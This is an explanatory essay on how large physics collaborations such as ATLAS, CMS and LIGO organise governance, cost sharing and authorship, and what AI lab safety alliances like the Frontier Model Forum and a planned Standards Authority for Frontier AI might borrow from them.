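# What AI safety cooperation between labs can learn from large physics collaborations

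## How physics collaborations and AI safety alliances are organised

A large physics collaboration is a group of universities and research institutes that together build one experiment, run it for decades and publish its results under a common name. The best-known collaborations work at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and record what happens when protons collide at nearly the speed of light. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration searches for gravitational waves, the faint stretching of space that reaches Earth after distant black holes merge. The scientists in each collaboration come from many countries and mostly have different employers, and most of the agreements between their institutes are not legally binding.

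The companies that build the most capable AI models compete for customers, staff and computing power, but a flaw that one of them finds in its model may well exist in the others' models too. Several already exchange safety information and are discussing common standards. Physicists have spent decades getting independent institutes to pool work, report faults and check one another's results, so AI companies may be able to borrow some of their rules. Whether a rule would work outside physics depends on why it works there, and much of the reason is that the institutes share a machine.

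### One machine, thousands of people

Particle physicists formed groups of several thousand because their experiments required it. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's main accelerator, is a ring 27 kilometres round, and it produces the particles worth finding so rarely that physicists must sift through enormous numbers of collisions. ATLAS, one of four large experiments on the ring, has a detector 25 metres in diameter and 44 metres long that weighs about 7,000 tonnes. Its electronics and computers keep only one collision in 20,000. Even so, the LHC experiments have accumulated more than two exabytes (two billion gigabytes) of data. Hoecker (2026), who had led ATLAS until the year before, gave these figures in *The ATLAS Experiment at CERN* to an audience of people building open-source language models. His first lesson for them was to collaborate out of necessity, because very large projects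 exceed what any single group can do.

The physicists could not simply buy such a detector either. *The ATLAS experiment at the CERN-LHC* (Nessi and Nordberg, 2011) describes how they developed much of the technology with industry. They then built components at institutes around the world, shipped them to CERN and spent five years assembling them underground. Managers tracked 817 main work packages and 1,509 intermediate milestones. An institute that made one layer of the detector had little to show for its work until the other institutes' layers worked too.

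Gravitational-wave physics needs fewer people, but they also depend on shared instruments. The signal is a change in length far smaller than an atomic nucleus. LIGO uses two detectors, one in Louisiana and one in Washington State, because a gravitational wave disturbs both, which helps researchers rule out local disturbances such as a passing lorry. According to LIGO's *Our Collaborations*, members of the collaboration analyse the data, work on how the detectors run and behave, and develop future large detectors. The collaboration has over 1,200 scientists from more than 100 institutions in 18 countries.

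The collaborations at CERN are larger. By Hoecker's count, ATLAS has 6,000 members in 248 institutes and 41 countries, including engineers, technicians and students. About 2,900 of them are scientific authors, whose names go on the papers. CMS, the other general-purpose experiment on the ring and ATLAS's direct rival, has over 6,000 members from 286 institutes in around 60 countries, according to CMS's *Collaboration*. The other two, LHCb and ALICE, are more specialised. LHCb, which studies small differences between matter and antimatter, announced in June that it was about to pass 2,000 members, roughly double its size 15 years earlier (LHCb, 2026). ALICE, which studies collisions of heavy nuclei, has 1,836 members from 167 institutes in 39 countries (ALICE, *39 countries, 167 institutes, 1836 members*). These totals depend on who is included. Wells (2024), in *Large Collaborative international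 scientific endeavours and open science*, put ATLAS at "more than 3000" people, most likely because she left out the engineers and technicians.

All these people need the same instrument for decades, and a group that left ATLAS could not build its own detector. The LHC took data from 2009 to 2026 and, according to CMS, will deliver far higher collision rates from 2030. Until then, the members have upgrades to install and old data to analyse.

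### How ATLAS runs itself

Four groups of physicists proposed general-purpose detectors for the LHC. Two of them, EAGLE and ASCOT, merged in 1992 to form ATLAS, and another was CMS. Physicists with similar ideas had formed these groups themselves, meeting at workshops and testing their ideas with small grants before asking for large ones. The memorandum of understanding, a legally non-binding statement of who would contribute what, dates from 1998, ten years before the LHC started up.

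The members of ATLAS are institutes, and people belong through them. An institute is typically a university physics group or a national laboratory. Small institutes can combine into a single institution, so the 248 institutes form 177 institutions. Each institution sends one representative to the collaboration board, which sets policy and elects the leaders. Each representative has one vote, regardless of the institution's size or wealth.

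To vote under the constitution that CMS (2015) adopted, an institution normally needs at least three physicists for whom it pays a share of the running costs. It must also do its part of the common work, and a new institution must wait at least a year before it can vote.

The ATLAS board met three or four times a year when Nessi and Nordberg described it. Its most visible job is to choose the spokesperson, the collaboration's scientific leader. According to ATLAS's *The Collaboration*, the spokesperson serves for two years and can win one further term. Peter Jenni, who helped to found the experiment, held the post from 1992 to 2009. The next four spokespersons each served four years, according to ATLAS's list of office-holders. They came from CERN, Birmingham, Freiburg and CERN again, and Stephane Willocq of the University of Massachusetts now holds the post.

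The spokesperson works with a small management team of one or two deputies, a technical coordinator, a resources coordinator who looks after money and people, and an upgrade coordinator. A wider executive board steers the daily work and includes the leaders of the detector systems and of activities such as computing and physics analysis. The collaboration board elects or endorses all its members.

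Most of the work is done below the level of central management. The institutes that build and maintain a detector system, such as the calorimeters that measure particles' energy, run it as a kind of sub-collaboration, with its own managers and board of institutes. ATLAS's central managers monitor the system's quality and schedule but do not keep its accounts. Physicists analyse the data in working groups open to all of them, and they usually choose their own questions.

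Decisions move up through these layers. If two groups of engineers favour different sensors for the same part of the detector, they debate the choice first among themselves and in the steering group of their detector system, and then before a technical management board. The executive board looks for a consensus, and the collaboration board makes the final decision and may vote on it. A physics result takes a parallel route, from individuals and university groups to a working group, then to the physics coordinators and an editorial board.

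Under CMS's written rules, when consensus fails, the collaboration board sets a date for the decision, circulates the arguments in writing and decides at a later meeting, usually by simple majority. The spokesperson's management board can recommend a decision. If the institutes' representatives on the collaboration board disagree with the recommendation, they send it back with their reasons and then decide.

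Two bodies outside the collaboration oversee this work. The Resources Review Board (RRB) brings together the funding agencies, the public bodies that pay for each country's part in the experiment. A CERN director chairs it, and its members meet about twice a year to examine and approve budgets. The LHC Experiments Committee consists of independent scientists who review proposals and then compare progress with agreed milestones. They report to CERN rather than to ATLAS. As Wells described, when they find a problem, the experiment, CERN's management and the funding agencies all hear of it.

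### Who can give orders to whom

Almost nobody in ATLAS can give orders in the way a company manager can. A physicist from Kyoto works for her university, which pays her salary and could dismiss her. The spokesperson, who works for a university on another continent, can do neither. Hoecker told his audience that large collaborations typically have no formal line management. Nordberg (2022), who had been ATLAS's resources coordinator for twelve years, said in *How do Large Collaborations Work?* that "Management can't dictate" and that a collaboration has "a Spokesperson, not a CEO".

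The spokesperson represents the collaboration to CERN, the funding agencies and the public, and heads the team that makes the daily decisions. The constitution that LHCb (2024) ratified also gives the spokesperson "the ultimate authority for production and dissemination of physics results", and lets project leaders direct the work on their own part of the detector. But the collaboration board has authority over all of them, and can dismiss any LHCb manager at any time by a two-thirds vote of its members, in consultation with CERN's management.

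An institute has several reasons to deliver the component it pledged. Its funding agency has signed for the component, and everyone else can see whether it arrives. Nessi and Nordberg wrote that whoever signs up for a piece of the detector takes on "a moral, financial and technical responsibility" for it. If the institute falls behind, the managers can review its work in detail, send help at the common expense or rearrange who does what. The institute's physicists also want the data, which is probably a stronger motive than any written commitment.

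Insiders admit that governing by consensus has drawbacks. Hoecker says that choosing between rival technologies is painful when people have put years into each of them, and that expert reviewers too rarely recommend stopping projects that should be stopped. Nordberg described a habit of leaving tough decisions until the last moment the schedule allows. Both men spent years in ATLAS's management, so their accounts of a trusting community deserve some skepticism. But the constitutions of CMS and LHCb support their description of where power lies. The two men's complaints also support it, because a leader who could give orders would not find it so hard to cancel projects.

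### CERN and the collaborations it hosts

ATLAS and CMS, two collaborations at CERN, announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in July 2012, though newspapers often credit CERN itself. CERN is an intergovernmental organisation that twelve European states founded by a treaty that came into force in September 1954. It now has 25 member states. Each government appoints two delegates to the CERN Council, which sets policy, approves the budget and appoints a Director-General to manage the laboratory. Orders within CERN run from the top down, but they reach fewer people than one might expect. At the end of 2023 CERN had 2,666 staff, while 12,370 visiting scientists used its facilities.

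Wells explained that since the 1980s CERN has paid for accelerators mainly from member states' contributions, while the collaborating institutes have built and operated the experiments with support from their own funding agencies. As the host laboratory, CERN provides the site, the beam and technical support, and a board under the Director-General decides whether to approve an experiment. CERN also employs physicists who work on the experiments, and in that role it is one of many participating institutes.

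The collaborations take some care over the boundary between themselves and CERN. LHCb does not let a CERN employee chair its board, although its technical coordinator must be one. CERN reported that Gautier Hamel de Monchenault gave up the leadership of CMS eight months early when he became CERN's Director for Research and Computing.

At LIGO, the laboratory and the collaboration are less clearly separated. The LIGO Laboratory, which operates the two American detectors with money from the US National Science Foundation, is the largest member of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration, and the collaboration's spokesperson belongs to the laboratory's directorate. The collaboration's structure is otherwise familiar. Under its *LSC Bylaws*, a council governs, a spokesperson and a management team lead, and working groups and committees handle the day-to-day work.

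A proposed "CERN for AI" usually means a new laboratory that governments would found and pay for. AI companies that want to cooperate without waiting for a treaty can learn more from physics collaborations, whose members kept their own employers and budgets.

### The AI companies and their alliances

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system that matches or exceeds the most capable models in use. Because the models that qualify change whenever somebody releases a better one, lawmakers have defined the term by the amount of computation used in training. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the thresholds as 10^25 arithmetic operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York. The companies that develop these models are called frontier labs, and the leading ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

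The AI labs' main standing alliance is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-supported non-profit formed in July 2023. Its six members are all American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In June, its executive director told a committee of the US House of Representatives that its core mission is to bring leading developers together to advance the safety and security of frontier AI (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). By then the FMF had allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations, worked on common practices for managing risk, and set up a private channel for members to warn one another of threats and vulnerabilities. It has a policy against lobbying.

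The FMF is a much smaller organisation than ATLAS. Running the ATLAS experiment costs about 21 million Swiss francs a year, by Hoecker's figures, which is more than twice what the FMF had allocated to research in almost three years. The comparison is not quite fair, because the companies do most of their safety work in-house and the FMF's total excludes it. But this reliance on in-house work is also the main structural difference. Each company trains its own models on computers that it owns or rents, and the FMF has no shared equipment, comparable to the ATLAS detector, that its members need and could not build alone. The head of an AI company can also give orders that an ATLAS spokesperson never would, but only within that company.

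Governments have also built their own links with AI developers. The UK's AI Security Institute tests new models, and in April 2026 it published an evaluation of how well OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could carry out cyberattacks. In the United States, many developers have voluntary channels to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as Meserole testified. Each of these channels connects one company with one government, so a rival lab may learn nothing from it until someone publishes the findings.

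Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it around the turn of the year, without government oversight.

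Members of AI safety alliances of any form can take on three practical tasks together. The least ambitious is shared evaluation, in which several labs run, exchange or accept the same safety test. For example, labs might agree on one way to measure whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, so that scores from different companies are comparable. Physicists face a similar problem when two experiments measure the same particle with different detectors.

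Incident sharing means telling other labs about failures, near misses, attacks or vulnerabilities. This is different from reporting them to a government, which may have good reasons not to pass the information on. The nearest equivalent in a physics collaboration is a member reporting that part of the detector has been malfunctioning, perhaps because of her own mistake, before colleagues use its data in a result.

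Joint safety research is the most extensive form of cooperation. Scientists from several labs plan, carry out and publish a study together, for instance on how to detect that a model is deceiving its users. This is the closest to what ATLAS does every day, and it requires the most from the companies. A shared evaluation need not reveal much more than a score, and an incident report need not reveal more than one weakness, but joint research could give a competitor's staff access to a model that nobody outside the company has seen. The labs would also have to decide who does which part of the work, who pays for it, and what happens if a lab does less than it promised.

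## Agreements and cost sharing without legal force

The LHC experiments settle most of these questions in two sets of memoranda of understanding, one for building a detector and one for running it. The second set is closer to what AI companies would need, because running costs recur every year, long after the initial enthusiasm has faded. CERN's *Memorandum of Understanding for Maintenance and Operation* (2014) gives the terms for one LHC detector in fourteen articles.

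Each funding agency, or in some cases an institute, signs its own copy of the agreement with CERN, the host laboratory, and the copies together make up the full agreement. The preamble says that it is "not legally binding" but that the experiment's success depends on every member keeping to it. If a member fails to contribute, the collaboration deals with the matter first, and the RRB steps in if necessary.

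Funding agencies were slow to sign ATLAS's agreement, which dates from 2002. Five years later, according to Nordberg's *Status of ATLAS Resources* (2007), 38 of the 40 agencies had signed, including Switzerland, which had done so only that month. Brazil had not signed, but it owed only 2,000 Swiss francs (CHF) in overdue running costs, so it had apparently been paying anyway.

Some rules at CERN do have legal force. *Organization and governance of the large LHC experimental collaborations* (Wells, 2022) describes CERN's General Conditions as the legally binding basis for taking part in any experiment there. They contain the rules for visiting scientists and CERN's duties as host, and they override the MoU if the two conflict. CERN's founding convention also gives the Director-General authority over institutes' staff and property on the site. CERN can therefore make visiting physicists follow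 its safety rules, but nobody can use the MoU to sue their universities over a missing contribution.

### Components, staff and cash

Institutes pay for most of a new detector in kind, delivering finished components instead of money. Nordberg compared this to a potluck, where all the guests may bring salad. The collaboration therefore lists the items that nobody has offered and collects money for them, which he called a "tax". The structures that hold the detector in place are a typical example.

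ATLAS's members agreed in this way to build a detector worth CHF 475 million in 1995 prices. That figure excludes their own staff, research and prototypes. As Wells explained, the agreements value a component at its "core" cost, which includes purchases and outside labour but not the institute's own wages. Two institutes that deliver identical components therefore get identical credit, even if engineers in one institute's country earn three times as much. ATLAS kept no central reserve for overruns, and finishing the detector cost another CHF 72 million.

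Once the detector is running, an institute that contributed a component must also help staff and maintain it. The MoU divides the running costs into three categories, according to who pays.

Category A covers the costs the whole collaboration shares. According to Nordberg, ATLAS spent CHF 9.0 million on these costs in 2006, mostly on technical services, the magnets and computing, but also on a secretariat and mobile phones. Agencies normally pay their share in cash, and every institute owes at least a fixed minimum.

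Category B covers the costs of a particular detector system, and the institutes responsible for that system pay them. In 2006 these costs came to CHF 3.5 million for things like repairs, cables and gases. The institutes also supplied the equivalent of 130 full-time staff, which was probably worth far more than the cash. If a system needs major modifications, responsibility passes to the whole collaboration, and the RRB must approve the money. A small university group that built a faulty component therefore does not have to rebuild it alone.

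CERN pays for category C, its general expenses as host laboratory, out of its own budget. The collaboration decides how to divide expenses between categories A and B, and CERN's Director-General decides what belongs in category C.

### The Resources Review Board's year

In spring the collaboration presents the RRB with last year's spending, a proposal for next year and estimates for the three years after that. Over the summer a Scrutiny Group appointed by the RRB reviews the figures critically and tries to agree with the collaboration on the category A estimates. The RRB approves the budget in autumn, and CERN invoices the agencies.

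Delegates from KEK, Japan's accelerator laboratory, write reports on the meetings of the LHC's Resources Review Board (RRB). The board considered the experiments' requests for 2026 in April 2025, according to *第60回 LHC RRB 報告* (2025). By October, the Scrutiny Group had found no problems with the requests, and the board approved ATLAS's running budget, according to *第61回 LHC RRB 報告* (2025). The meetings are short and fairly public. The agenda for CERN's *Plenary RRB 62nd Meeting* (2026) allowed one hour for the joint session of all the experiments, which anyone could follow by video.

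The agencies do sometimes refuse. At the same October meeting, ATLAS's managers asked for a "strategic fund" of up to CHF 2.4 million so they could react quickly if something went wrong with the detector's upgrade. Delegates objected, and the board left the fund unapproved pending further talks.

Article 10.8 covers a more serious deadlock, in which the RRB cannot agree on the costs or on how to share them. The last agreed arrangement then continues until it can. An agency that wants a smaller share gains nothing by stalling, because it still owes its old share, and the detector keeps running during the dispute. However, the rule favours those content with the existing split, and it works badly when costs are rising. ATLAS's category A estimate for 2008 was CHF 13.8 million, and a budget frozen at the 2006 level would have covered only about two thirds of it.

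### Splitting the bill by authors

Under the MoU, institutes share category A costs in proportion to how many of their scientists have a PhD or equivalent and are entitled to sign the collaboration's papers. The collaboration updates the list of these scientists every year, as of 30 September. If the category A budget is B and the collaboration has N such scientists, an institute with n of them pays B × n/N.

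Suppose a small experiment has a category A budget of CHF 1 million and three institutes, North, Lake and Hill, with 50, 30 and 20 PhD-level authors. The budget works out to CHF 10,000 per author. Hill then adds five people with doctorates who have done little for the experiment.

| Institute | Authors before | Pays before (CHF) | Authors after | Pays after (CHF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 50 | 500,000 | 50 | 476,190 |
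| Lake | 30 | 300,000 | 30 | 285,714 |
| Hill | 20 | 200,000 | 25 | 238,095 |

The padding costs Hill an extra CHF 38,095, and about as much again next year if the names stay on the list. The extra names also lower the price per author, so North and Lake pay less and Hill's increase is slightly smaller than it would otherwise be. In a collaboration with thousands of authors, they would hardly change that price, so an institute pays nearly the full price for every name it adds.

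Hill could instead try to save money by listing only ten of its twenty physicists. But the other ten would then lose their place on the collaboration's papers, which matters a good deal to physicists looking for their next job. The formula works because it is based on authorship, which institutes want and others can check in the published papers. It does not count doctoral students, so an institute can train any number of them without raising its share.

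The number of authors is a rough measure of what an institute gets out of an experiment. A physicist who wants to add a friend to the author list may not be the one who pays, but her funding agency receives the invoice and can ask why the extra names are there. ATLAS evidently thought the measure was good enough to use more widely, because in 2007 it proposed sharing category B costs by number of authors too, with an adjustment for what each institute had originally agreed to build.

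The formula also spreads the cost across many countries. According to KEK, the United States had 19.9% of ATLAS's authors in October 2025, followed by the United Kingdom with 11.6% and Germany with 11.5%. Japan came tenth with 3.0%.

### Why institutes pay without a court

Sociologists became interested in CERN partly because groups of this size seemed to manage without much formal authority. Karin Knorr Cetina, who observed experiments there for years, described them in *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) as communitarian, meaning that members come to see the collaboration, rather than themselves, as doing the physics. *Collisions and Collaboration* (2011), a study of ATLAS edited by Max Boisot, Nordberg and others, focuses more on the detector, a shared object around which groups with very different skills could organise their work. Nordberg's own explanation is close to Knorr Cetina's. He lists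 shared vision, a willingness to accept "less glorious tasks" and trust that colleagues will meet their commitments under the MoU.

An economist would first point out that members who default could lose access to the data and the goodwill of colleagues whose help they will need next year. Defaults are also hard to hide, because the resources coordinator must point them out at every autumn meeting, where the funding agencies can compare what each has paid.

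ATLAS's accounts can help test these explanations. In April 2012, funding agencies owed the experiment CHF 8.9 million for category A, according to CERN's *Updates to Financial Report* (2012). Most of this was the current year's bill, including CHF 3.2 million owed by the United States. Only 1.1% of the money due for earlier years was unpaid. By late October, according to CERN's next *Updates to Financial Report* (2012), the total owed had fallen to CHF 1.2 million and the unpaid share from earlier years to 0.35%. Despite the euro crisis, Spain had cleared CHF 350,000 from previous years and Portugal CHF 110,000.

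The agencies' payment record is good, but the accounts do not show why they paid. They may have disliked seeing their names on a list, or they may have always meant to pay and been waiting for their governments' paperwork. The American payment, for instance, arrived between September and late October, which looks more like an annual routine than a response to pressure.

Some debts remained unpaid. Morocco owed CHF 208,381 from earlier years in April and the same amount in October. It had already been in arrears in 2007, along with Armenia, Belarus and Brazil, and all four were in arrears again in 2012. ATLAS kept billing them as members, so it cannot have cut off access to the data whenever a member fell behind. It seems to have tolerated small debts and kept asking for payment. In 2007 Nordberg reported negotiations over recovery plans and assured the other agencies that "due contributions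 are not forgotten".

Russia was the largest debtor in 2007, owing CHF 764,000 of the CHF 1.36 million overdue in category A. By April 2012 it had no category A debt from earlier years, but it still owed CHF 1.7 million for the detector's construction, some of it dating back to 1996. It paid off only CHF 188,000 of that by October. A country that needs the detector to run next year has a reason to pay its running costs, but much less reason to pay for construction that others have already covered. This is thin evidence from one country, but it fits the economist's explanation better than the communitarian one, since people moved only by loyalty would presumably have paid both bills.

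The communitarian explanation better accounts for how other agencies respond when money is missing. In 2007, ATLAS lacked pledges for CHF 2.7 million of its completion cost. Its managers invited agencies that had already met their obligations to make extra contributions, which would be credited against future bills. In a purely commercial arrangement, the agencies that had paid on time might have refused to cover for those that had not.

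The largest test came after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The CERN Council said it intended to let CERN's agreements with Russia end, and began to review those with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international laboratory near Moscow. Mnich, then CERN's research director, estimated what the experiments would lose if both left (*CERN Status and News*, 2023). Russia's share of the running costs was about CHF 2.3 million a year and JINR's was 0.8 million, together 6% of the total. The other funding agencies would each pay about 6.4% more to make up the difference. When Russia's agreements were about to end, the experiments drew up their requests for 2025 without any Russian money (Mnich, *CERN Status and News*, 2024).

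Equipment and people were harder to replace than cash. The ATLAS and CMS upgrades stood to lose CHF 19.8 million in contributions, and ATLAS prepared seven amendments to its MoU to redistribute its share among the institutes working on the same detector systems. Mnich had warned that equal sharing might not work where a component needed special expertise. He also estimated that the equivalent of 80 full-time staff essential to running the experiments might have to leave.

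In each of these cases, the collaborations coped mainly by spreading a small loss over many members, and hardly at all by forcing the defaulter to pay. This works less well when many agencies are short of money at once. Goodwill helps to collect money that an agency has promised, but it doesn't stop a government from promising less in the future. According to KEK (2026), some funding agencies expected large budget cuts in March 2026, and ALICE and LHCb were under pressure to shrink their planned upgrades, which would considerably harm the science.

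### The plan for an AI standards authority

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would face the same problem of getting its members to keep their agreements. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he thought its funding would need to be "substantial" and come mostly from industry, because the organisation would have to hire first-rate technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. OpenAI confirmed in September that the three companies were working on it.

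The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight. In late July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration might soon agree on one. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the White House, as Stan reported, and they went ahead on their own.

The Chinese journalist 李 reported in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the authority would support third-party testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit outside auditors. It would also spell out how labs should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments. The working group had not decided who would join, whether the authority should run tests itself, or how it would divide that work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The group did not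 expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations, though the standards might apply to them later.

In September the group was still discussing possible leaders, some of whom nobody had yet approached. By mid-October the White House was involved again. Londono (2026) reported in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that it had released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with some of the leading AI companies, as a path towards self-regulation. The September reports did not explain what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules, and the Joint Commitment, which is also voluntary, does not resolve that question.

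SAFA's stated model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. FINRA is a private organisation, but its power comes from federal law, which requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join it. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. A firm expelled from FINRA generally cannot keep trading securities for the public, whereas a lab expelled from SAFA could keep selling its models.

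As reported, SAFA has FINRA's tasks but a legal position more like that of ATLAS, and it lacks a shared detector that gives members a reason to keep their commitments. Its founders might create a substitute by pooling money for a testing centre with more computing power and more sensitive test material than any one lab could assemble, and opening it only to members that had paid and complied. Or large customers and insurers could insist on certified models, so that a lab without a certificate lost business. Companies can also sign binding contracts with one another, within the limits of antitrust law. These would give SAFA enforceable rules on confidentiality and access, similar to CERN's General Conditions, while promises about who contributes what could remain looser.

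### What a voluntary body could copy

The MoU's rule that contributors maintain what they supply would suit shared evaluations well. A lab that supplied a test of whether models help people make biological weapons would also have to keep it working, replacing leaked questions and adding harder ones as models improved. SAFA could value such contributions at an agreed price for computing and outside labour, as physicists do with core cost, to avoid arguments about what each company pays its engineers.

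To divide the shared bill, the labs would need something to count in place of authors. Counting safety researchers, perhaps the nearest equivalent, would raise a lab's fee for each one it hired, so SAFA would be charging labs for the work it exists to encourage. The computing power used for training is a better guide to a lab's importance, but companies guard the figures. Revenue may be the most practical measure, at least for companies whose accounts outsiders audit, with a minimum fee for those that earn little. All of these would be less convenient than an author list, which anyone can check and which the institutes have their own reasons to get right.

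The rule for deadlocks would work for fees much as it does at CERN, because a company could not cut its bill by refusing to agree. But the rule could do harm if it also applied to safety standards. If last year's tests stayed in force until everyone accepted new ones, a lab that expected to fail the new tests would have a reason to delay them, and AI tests may already be too easy after a year. SAFA could keep the rule for its budget and let a majority, or an independent panel, update the tests.

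The list of arrears is the easiest practice to copy. Twice a year SAFA could publish a table of the money, test results and incident reports each lab had promised and what it had delivered. This would need no statute, only a staff member allowed to report shortfalls bluntly. But the list works at CERN partly because the funding agencies that read it control the institutes' money and do not run the experiment themselves. In SAFA each company would fund the body, do the work and be subject to the rules, so all the members might prefer a vague table. A scrutiny group of outsiders, with the right to see the accounts and publish its own comments, would make it harder for them to keep the table vague.

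SAFA would also have far fewer members to cover the costs if one left. ATLAS had 40 funding agencies in 2007, and even if the United States had left with its 19.9% of the authors, the remaining members' category A shares would have risen by about 25%. If three companies split SAFA's costs equally and one left, the other two would each pay 50% more. With six equal members, the number in the Frontier Model Forum, the increase would be 20%.

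## Authorship in return for shared work

A physics experiment needs its members' work as well as their money. Members have to sit in the control room at night, calibrate the instrument, maintain the software and find out why a sensor has stopped working, all of which physicists call service work. A young physicist who wants a permanent job might do better to leave the calibration to somebody else and spend her time analysing data, which can build her reputation, but if everyone did that, there would be no reliable data to analyse.

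The collaborations deal with this problem largely through authorship. In most sciences people sign the papers they worked on, but members of a large physics collaboration qualify as authors by doing their share of work for the experiment, and their names then go on every paper the collaboration publishes. Someone who spent two years calibrating a detector is therefore also an author when others publish a discovery made with it.

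Members receive authorship on many papers in return for their work. LIGO publishes jointly with Virgo, which has a detector near Pisa, and KAGRA, which has one in Japan. The three collaborations released 22 papers in the second half of 2025, according to LIGO Magazine's *A cornucopia of results* (2026). Authorship also discourages people from leaving. According to CMS, a physicist who quits the collaboration stops signing its papers a year later. If she joins another large experiment, she will probably have to wait before she can sign its papers.

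### LIGO's formula

The LIGO Scientific Collaboration turns each member's time into a number. Under the bylaws of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration (2024), a group reports how many hours a week each member spends on research, averaged over a year and capped at 35, and what fraction of that research is for LIGO. The formula is:

Member Work Contribution = research hours × LIGO fraction ÷ 35

To become an author, a member of two groups needs contributions that total at least 0.2, or seven hours a week, across both groups. She must also have given at least 50% of her research effort to LIGO since she became eligible to qualify. Amendments in 2025 did not change this rule, according to the change log of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration (2025).

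New members also have to wait before they become authors. The collaboration revises its author list every February and August. The February list adds people who joined before 15 June of the previous year, and the August list adds those who joined before 15 December. The wait is therefore between about eight and fourteen months, depending on when someone joins.

A lecturer who teaches for most of the week has 14 hours left for research and spends 60% of them on LIGO, so her contribution is 14 × 0.6 ÷ 35 = 0.24. She qualifies for authorship once she has waited long enough, because her contribution is above 0.2 and more than half of her research is for LIGO. A postdoctoral researcher in the same group does research for all 35 hours of his week and gives 40% of them to LIGO and the rest to a radio telescope, so his contribution is 35 × 0.4 ÷ 35 = 0.4. He does not qualify, even though he works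 14 hours a week for LIGO and she works 8.4, because most of his research is for the telescope.

The 50% test is stricter for anybody with more than 14 research hours a week, and it mainly excludes people whose main commitment is to another project. Below 14 hours, the 0.2 threshold is stricter, and a member with fewer than seven research hours cannot meet it. The spokesperson can make exceptions for illness or parental leave. The postdoc can also petition to sign a particular paper, subject to the management team's agreement.

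The formula doesn't depend on the kind of work a member does, so the lecturer could spend all her LIGO hours on her favourite analysis and still sign every paper. The collaboration makes her group responsible for service work instead. In policies still marked as under development, the LIGO Scientific Collaboration (2023) expected each group to contribute an average of 7 × N hours a week to infrastructure and operations, where N is the group's number of members, excluding undergraduates, students who are not authors, administrators and emeritus members.

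A group with eight such members would owe 56 hours a week, or 1.6 full-time people. It could ask everyone for a day a week, or give nearly all the work to two people and leave the other six free to analyse data. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration counts many jobs towards this total. In its 2025 governance plans, it labels even the posts of spokesperson and ombudsperson as operations work ("INFRAOPS"), although most of the need is for less prominent tasks such as calibration and computing.

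Each group also pays an annual membership fee set by the management team and reports every year on its work. A review panel compares the report with the commitments in the group's previous MoU. If the panel is satisfied, LIGO's directorate signs a new MoU. A group that fails this review two years running loses its membership, and its members lose their authorship.

The annual review matters because each group reports its own hours for the formula. A generous group leader could report that a colleague spends half his research time on LIGO when he really spends a third. But each extra member raises N, so the group owes seven more hours of work a week, much as an institute at CERN pays more for each name it adds. The panel can also check whether the group delivered the software it promised much more easily than it can check how members spent their time.

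### How CMS and ATLAS do it

CMS puts more of the burden on the individual. CMS's *Authorship* requires people who registered after 1 January 2015 to spend at least a year in the collaboration as a doctoral student or scientist, and to do six months of service work themselves. For physicists and engineers, the category A share of the running costs must also have been paid. Members who meet these conditions become authors automatically, although their team leader can withhold their names.

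CMS adds a future author's service work to what her institute owes as soon as she is registered. The team leader can avoid this by putting the application on hold, but the year's wait for authorship then starts only when he lifts the hold. An institute therefore has little reason to seek authorship for a summer visitor.

ATLAS has long given each newcomer a "qualification task", typically about 80 working days of technical work spread over a year. The newcomer might improve the software that identifies electrons or test parts for an upgrade, and an experienced member supervises the work and signs it off. ATLAS recently changed its qualification policy and had to rebuild the software that tracks each candidate's progress, according to *ATLAS Qualification Interface Refactoring Strategy* (2025).

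The two approaches have different weaknesses. Once a CMS member has done her six months, she has little personal reason to do more, so the collaboration has to get the rest of the work from her institute every year. LIGO requires a steady commitment from each author, but a member of a well-organised group may never have to do a night shift.

Authorship motivates people whose careers depend on publications. The experiments also rely on many engineers and technicians who maintain magnets and cooling systems for a salary and are never listed as authors on a physics paper.

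### Thousands of names in alphabetical order

In 2015 ATLAS and CMS published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass with 5,154 authors, whose names and institutions filled 24 of the paper's 33 pages. A university can tell from such a list that an applicant belonged to one of the two collaborations and did enough work to stay on its author list, but not whether she had any ideas about the Higgs boson.

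Shared authorship is hardest on people who do a great deal for one paper. In January 2025 the gravitational-wave detectors recorded an exceptionally clear signal, GW250114, from two merging black holes. According to LIGO Magazine, six people across four time zones wrote the discovery paper. They needed a good draft within a month because the collaborations wanted to publish before the tenth anniversary of the first detection. One of the six, Jacopo Tissino, was a doctoral student, and another student, Simona Miller, was one of the two main analysts who used the signal to confirm Stephen Hawking's prediction that the total surface area of black holes never shrinks. The published paper lists more than a thousand authors in alphabetical order, so a hiring committee has to learn what Tissino and Miller did from references, talks or the magazine.

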